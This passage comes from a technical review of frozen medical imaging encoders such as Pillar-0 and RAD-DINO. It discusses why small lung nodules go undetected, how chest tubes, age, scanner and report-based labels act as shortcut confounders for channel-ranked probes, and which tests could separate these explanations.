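Missing labels are unlikely to explain the gap of 0.18. Radiologists probably leave subtle findings out of their reports more often, and those scans then count as negative. Suppose 10% of scans have a finding, half of the reports omit it, and a probe separates the true groups with an AUROC of 0.85. About 5% of the scans labeled negative then actually have the finding. If the omitted cases look like the reported ones, the measured AUROC falls only to about 0.83. Omissions would also affect the fitting of the probe, but that effect would have to be much larger to produce the gap.

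The evidence is weaker on where the encoders lose these lesions. Chevli and colleagues attribute the loss to pooling, but they tested only pooled embeddings. A faint nodule could also disappear when software resizes the scan, or the encoder's early layers could fail to detect it. To show that pooling is the cause, the regional outputs of the same ten encoders would have to do better than the pooled embeddings on the same nodules.

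Another way to test the effect of size would be to compare how well the same encoder detects nodules from whole scans and from crops around the nodule. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses such crops to predict whether nodules are malignant. It gives CT-FM, one of the ten encoders, a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels around each nodule, and gives a second encoder a cube 50 mm wide. A nodule fills 343 times as much of that cube as it does of a cube 350 mm wide. But cropping requires knowing where the nodule is, just as the radiologists' boxes do.

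Chevli and colleagues recommend training encoders on individual regions or lesions. *Abnormality-Driven Representation Learning for Radiology Imaging* takes this approach, training the encoder on crops that contain the abnormality and then combining the frozen embeddings with a trained attention layer.

### Pillar-0's early plateau

In this benchmark, when Chevli and colleagues labelled each scan using the labels of its five most similar scans, Pillar-0 was among the top three encoders on all three groups of scans, even though it had not been trained on any of them. But its linear probes stopped improving early as the number of labelled scans grew, while those of the leading encoders kept improving. CT-SSG, a smaller encoder trained directly on labels, eventually overtook it.

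A plateau like this could mean that a linear probe cannot read the missing information from the pooled embedding. It also fits the idea that Pillar-0's channels largely repeat one another, because a probe needs few examples to learn a few independent signals and then has little left to learn. In either case, labelling more scans would do little to improve detection of small nodules.

The fitting method may have contributed too. Chevli and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every encoder and didn't rescale the channels. A fixed penalty restricts the probe more when an encoder's channel values are small, because the probe then needs larger weights. Choosing the penalty separately for each encoder and number of scans would show whether the plateau is real. Either way, the curves stop at the number of scans in this benchmark, far fewer than the linear heads compared earlier were trained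 on.

### What a channel ranking can miss

Pooling limits what CCP's ranking can find. The example lesion raised a channel's value by 5 in one of 1,024 regions, and after averaging, the channel's AUROC was 0.54. When a finding is rare, the AUROCs of useless channels often differ from 0.5 by that much by chance in the 600 calibration scans, so many of them would rank above that channel.

A good overall AUROC can hide this failure. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.734 for lung nodules with ten channels, but CT-RATE's label doesn't separate large nodules from small ones. The AUROC for a group of positive scans is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its subgroups. If half of the positive scans had large nodules with an AUROC of 0.90 and half had small ones with 0.57, the overall AUROC would be about 0.735, even though the ten channels detected small nodules only slightly better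 than chance. Reporting AUROC separately by nodule size and density would show whether this is happening.

A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may have had too few labels. In the earlier example, a mean-difference probe on the same 1,152 channels scored 0.59 with 600 calibration scans and 0.79 with 39,000.

The information may also have a form that a weighted sum can't use. For example, a channel's value might typically be 0 in healthy scans and either +2 or −2 in scans with a nodule, depending on which lung the nodule is in. If both sides are equally common, the averages with and without a nodule are the same, and the channel's AUROC is 0.5. Taking the absolute value raises it to about 0.86 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A small nonlinear network could learn to do this, but neither CCP nor a linear head on that channel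 could.

Better pooling may also help. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* reports that most of the frozen CT encoders it compared scored above 0.80 on CT-RATE, although their original papers reported about 0.75. The scores were probably higher because the new probes were trained with several learning rates and several ways of pooling the regional outputs, including a small attention layer that learns which regions to emphasise. Since the learning rates changed along with the pooling, the experiment doesn't show how much the pooling contributed. The paper also gives no separate results for small lesions.

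A series of tests on the same small nodules could narrow down where an encoder such as Pillar-0 loses them. Each row applies only if the tests above it have failed.

| Test | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pooled embedding, with many labels | The embedding holds a faint trace that a small calibration set can't reveal |
| Nonlinear classifier on the pooled embedding | The embedding holds the information, but a weighted sum can't read it |
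| Attention layer on the regional outputs | The encoder detects the nodules, but its usual pooling hides them |
| Probe on the regions inside a radiologist's box | The encoder responds to the nodules, but they are hard to find without knowing where to look |
| Separate classifier trained on crops of the original scan | The scan shows the nodules, but the encoder or the resizing loses them |

If even the last test failed, the labels might be wrong, or the nodules might be too faint to see in the scan.

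## Chest tubes, age and other things a finding's channels may be reading

A channel can predict a finding without responding to it. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, patients with calcified arteries tend to be old, and a hospital may scan its sickest patients on one machine. A channel that responds to the tube, the age or the scanner can therefore rank in CCP's top ten. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*.

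*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of chest radiographs in which 74% of the images with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) show a chest tube, compared with 11% of the others. A channel that took the shortcut of detecting only tubes, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.5 + (0.74 − 0.11)/2, or about 0.81, which is higher than CCP-10's average on CT-RATE.

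### Small pneumothoraces with and without a tube

Li and colleagues compared eight image encoders on 4,758 radiographs, half of them with a pneumothorax. They first trained a linear head on each frozen encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder and head together. They also trained one network, SegFormer, from scratch. They evaluated each model in five rounds of cross-validation, testing on patients not used in training.

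To look for shortcuts, they took the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces by area (595 cases) and split them by whether the image shows a tube. The table gives the median sensitivity, the share of these cases that the model detected.

| Encoder | No tube, frozen | No tube, fine-tuned | Tube, frozen | Tube, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.483 | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.837 | 0.859 |
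| CheXagent | 0.520 | 0.448 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| DINOv2 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.517 | 0.379 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.440 | 0.379 | 0.867 | 0.944 |
| SegFormer (from scratch) | – | 0.464 | – | 0.911 |

(The paper's supplementary table labels these numbers AUROC, but its text and figure call them sensitivity. Only sensitivity makes sense for a group in which every image is positive.)

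All eight encoders missed far more cases without a chest tube than with one. Only 138 of the small pneumothoraces lack a tube, about 28 per round, so the individual figures are rough. For example, RAD-DINO's 0.517 has an interval from 0.250 to 0.600. But the gap is much larger than this uncertainty.

Results on the paper's other task, outlining the pneumothorax, suggest that the cases without a tube were no harder to see than those with one. Seven of the eight frozen encoders outlined the cases without a tube slightly better, although all the outlines were poor.

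Li and colleagues overstate the weakness of the frozen results without a tube when they describe them as no better than random guessing. Random guessing would catch 48% of these cases only by also flagging 48% of healthy images, but Ark+'s frozen probe had an overall AUROC of 0.964, which corresponds to an error rate of about 10% at a balanced threshold. The probe must therefore respond to the pneumothorax as well as to the tube.

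Suppose the probe reads such a mixture, its scores follow bell curves, and a tube raises every score by the same amount. To match Ark+'s sensitivities of 0.939 with a tube and 0.483 without one, the probe would have to flag about half of the pneumothorax-free images that show a tube and only about 5% of those that don't. Li and colleagues could check this on the dataset's 266 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, but they don't report false positives by tube status. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of how much the tube contributes.

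Fine-tuning improved detection of pneumothorax in images without a chest tube for Ark+ and MedImageInsight in all five rounds, but the median fell for the other six encoders. SegFormer had the same gap without any earlier training. A classifier can therefore learn the shortcut from its training labels, whatever the encoder learned before. In this dataset the odds of a pneumothorax are 22 times as high when a tube is present, so a classifier can predict the label better by using the tube.

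An encoder may already associate chest drains with pneumothorax from its pretraining. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six image-text models by zero-shot prompting, which involves no training on pneumothorax labels. Five of them did better on images with chest drains than on images without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a rescaled measure of average precision. The abstract reports this for all six, but CXR-CLIP was an exception. The researchers used a detector to find drains in images without a pneumothorax, but they don't explain how they divided those images between the two comparisons. If the positive and negative images in one comparison all had drains, the drains couldn't help separate them, and something else, such as larger pneumothoraces, would have to explain the better score.

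For CT, the channel lists published by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues allow a first check, because CT-RATE has a label for medical material. Doctors also drain pleural effusions through tubes, but the lists for pleural effusion and medical material share no channels. Peribronchial thickening shares three channels with medical material (429, 457 and 904). The lack of overlap for effusion is mildly reassuring, but the medical material label covers many devices besides drains, and a channel that responds only to drains might not rank in that label's top ten.

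### Hiatal hernia, coronary calcification and age

The five channels that hiatal hernia and coronary calcification share (407, 490, 588, 607 and 981) may track age instead of either finding, since both conditions become more common with age. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't analyse their channels by age, so this is only a hypothesis.

Age alone could explain the hernia probe's score. Suppose ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years in patients with and without a hernia. If the patients with a hernia were 8.3 years older on average, ranking everyone by age would give an AUROC of 0.652, the same as the ten-channel hernia probe. For coronary calcification, the age difference would have to be 25 years to match the probe's 0.879, so that probe probably uses more than age.

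The two channels that rank highest for hernia, 1078 and 875, appear in no other finding's list, while three of the shared channels rank eighth to tenth. So the top two might respond to the hernia itself, and the shared ones to the kind of patient who has one.

One test is to rank the channels within age bands. For each channel, count only pairs of scans from patients of similar age:

A_j (within bands) = (same-band pairs in which the positive scan has the higher x_j) / (all same-band pairs)

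Within narrow age bands, a channel that measures only age would have an AUROC close to 0.5. If the five shared channels dropped out of the hernia list but stayed in the calcification list, age would be the likely reason they ranked highly for hernia. With only 600 calibration scans, the result would be noisy. If 60 scans showed a hernia and were spread evenly over four bands, each band's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.08. CT-RATE has enough training studies for a larger sample.

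A second test is to predict age from the five channels and compare the results with predictions from random sets of five. The scans should show neither a hernia nor calcified arteries. Otherwise, a channel that responds to calcium would also predict age, because older patients have more calcium in their arteries.

Another possible explanation for the overlap is anatomical. A hiatal hernia lies just behind the heart, so a coarse region of the scan may contain both the hernia and the coronary arteries. If this explains the overlap, it should persist among patients of similar age.

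### Decoding age, sex and scanner from frozen embeddings

Age can be predicted from some CT embeddings. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, fitted linear models to frozen 1,408-number embeddings of chest CTs from a lung cancer screening trial. On 2,199 held-out test patients, the models predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.999 and age with an average error of 2.7 years. All participants were between 55 and 74, so guessing the midpoint for everyone would give an average error of about 5 years if the ages were evenly spread. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.878 for race.

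Radiograph encoders give similar results. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted linear probes to embeddings of 15,000 patients from the CheXpert collection.

| Encoder | Age group | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 was trained on ordinary photographs, so an encoder doesn't need medical training for its embeddings to reveal who the patient is.

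But a probe for a finding doesn't necessarily use everything that another probe can decode. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested separately what probes can decode and what the finding probes use, on 230,697 radiographs. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they used linear regression to predict every channel from the characteristic, then subtracted the prediction. They retrained the probes for ten findings on what remained and recorded the fall in AUROC, averaged over six encoders.

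| Characteristic | AUROC for decoding it | Fall in AUROC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these characteristics to decode but had the smallest effect. The strength of the association between a characteristic and the finding in patients, measured by their odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in the fall. Age was among the five characteristics with the largest effect. Age and accompanying diseases are therefore more likely than sex to be confounders in a channel list.

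The fall of 0.018 after adjusting for heart failure could mean that the probes had used a shortcut, or that the adjustment removed part of the signal for the findings. Heart failure often causes pleural effusions and an enlarged heart, so subtracting everything that predicts it also removes some of the information about both.

An encoder's outputs can also reveal the site or scanner an image came from. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) probes brain MRI encoders, with a random-weight network as a control, and finds that a network's outputs can reveal the site even without training. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, linear probes could identify the scanner from all 11 encoders tested. How well they did so was almost unrelated to how much each encoder's performance dropped on other datasets (rank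 correlation −0.09).

To show that a probe relies on the scanner to detect a finding, a study must show that the channel predicts the scanner, that the scanner is associated with the finding in the calibration scans, and that the probe's errors vary with the scanner. *A4-MR* (2026) found such errors when it tested probes on frozen MRI encoders across groups of patients and scanners. The scanner's manufacturer was the only consistent source of unequal performance.

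### Labels that follow the report

A channel that matches a label perfectly might still not match the disease, because most of these labels record what a radiologist wrote. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with stomach complaints have a small hiatal hernia, as do 200 of 1,000 patients without such complaints. Radiologists mention 160 of the hernias in the first group and 40 in the second. The software then labels 200 scans as positive, and 80% of them come from the first group, compared with 47% of the 1,800 negative scans. A channel that revealed only which group a patient belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.67 for "hernia", slightly better than the actual ten-channel probe, even though hernias are equally common in both groups.

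When an encoder is trained on reports, such habits can affect the results twice, because reports shape the channels during training and then supply the labels for ranking them. Relying on reports can also hide visible disease. Holland and colleagues found that radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the Merlin features that predicted later illness.

Researchers also have to decide how to label a scan when its report doesn't mention a finding. Askari and Golnari treat the finding as absent. Kim and colleagues exclude such cases, which avoids mistaking omissions for negatives but changes which scans are compared. For atelectasis, lung opacity and support devices, more than 90% of the remaining labels are positive, because radiologists seldom write that these are absent. The few remaining negatives are scans where someone had a reason to rule the finding out. A channel that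 ranks highly under one labeling method may not rank as highly under the other.

To test whether a channel follows the disease or what the report mentions, radiologists could reread a sample of scans using a fixed checklist, without seeing the reports. The informative scans are those with a hernia that the original report left out. If the channel's value is as high in these scans as in scans with a reported hernia, it follows the disease. If the value is as low as in scans with no hernia, the channel follows the report, or the hernias may be too small for it to detect. Comparing reported and unreported hernias of the same size would help distinguish the last two explanations.

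### Ways to reduce confounding

*Matched controls* make the positive and negative groups alike in some respect. In the chest-tube dataset, this would mean using equal numbers of positive and negative images among those with tubes, and equal numbers among those without. A channel that detected only tubes would then have an AUROC of 0.5. But the dataset has only 266 negative images with a tube, so one-to-one matching would keep only 892 of the 2,379 pneumothoraces. Matching on age and scanner as well would leave even fewer. Matching also works only for recorded characteristics.

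*Stratified ranking* uses the within-band formula above, with tube status or scanner in place of age if needed. It keeps more of the data than matching, but still leaves too few scans in each group when it combines several characteristics. The weights also need to be computed within bands. If CCP ranked channels within age bands but took its averages over all ages, channels that vary with age would still get weights that are too large.

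A researcher can instead *adjust* each channel for a confounder by regression, for example by replacing the channel's value x_j with x_j − b_j × age, where b_j is how much the channel changes per year of age. (Glyph's confounder adjustment has a similar purpose.) It is better to estimate b_j from scans without the finding, because otherwise the age term includes some of the finding's effect. A linear adjustment can also leave nonlinear traces of the confounder. After Askari and Golnari removed the linear traces of age, race and sex from RAD-DINO embeddings, a small neural network still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.994.

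Adjustment can still have practical benefits. On BiomedCLIP, patients under 40 with disease were more likely than those in the largest age group to be classed as having no finding, and removing the linear traces cut this gap from 0.167 to 0.054. Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation and found that the age gaps did not narrow, but they compared AUROCs within age groups. Removing an age term shifts the scores of everyone of the same age together. This changes who falls above a threshold but not the order within the group, so both results can be true.

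Whether to adjust for a variable such as age depends on the purpose. Age is legitimate evidence when estimating a patient's risk of coronary calcification, and removing it makes the estimate worse, but it is a confounder when claiming that channel 490 encodes calcification.

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. A link between one scanner and severe disease may well disappear at a new hospital, but doctors treat pneumothorax with tubes almost everywhere, and arteries calcify with age in every country, so the external-hospital scores for CCP-10 can't rule out either shortcut. A more useful external test would choose patients who don't fit the pattern, such as young people with calcified arteries and old people without them.

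### Are shortcuts easier to find in ten channels?

A defender of CCP could fairly reply that every classifier is open to shortcuts, and that a shortcut in a few named channels is easier to inspect than one spread over a full classifier. Comparing each of the 121 listed channels with age, sex, scanner and the presence of a tube would take only 484 calculations on stored numbers. If channel 407 turned out to measure age, one could delete it from the hernia probe, but a head trained on 1,152 channels could not be repaired so simply.

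However, a shortcut can be found without identifying specific channels. Li and colleagues found theirs by comparing a classifier's results with and without chest tubes, which works for any model. A short list of channels would have to help by letting researchers trace the shortcut to particular channels and remove it there, which works only if the cue and the finding occupy different channels. If each of the ten channels carries information about both age and hernia, removing the age information this way would also remove information about hernia.

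The evidence suggests that demographic information is hard to isolate in a few channels. Sourget and colleagues compared the average embeddings of different age, sex and race groups and found small differences spread over many channels. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (2025) also describes demographic information as distributed across the entire embedding and resistant to simple feature removal. Information about chest tubes may be more concentrated because they are visible objects, but nobody has shown this for Pillar-0's channels.

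Radiologists who look through the scans with the highest values in a channel might not notice that the channel tracks age, sex or race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a linear probe on a frozen radiograph model predicted these attributes better than three experienced radiologists did on 480 images.

A planted shortcut would test the reply directly. One could choose calibration scans so that a chest tube appears in 80% of those with a pleural effusion and 10% of those without. One group of inspectors would then examine the resulting ten-channel probe and another a full linear head, with neither group told about the tubes. The ten-channel probe would have to do better than the full head in two ways. Its inspectors should identify the tube more often, and deleting the channels they blame should restore detection of effusions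 without a tube while leaving the probe able to tell effusions from healthy scans.
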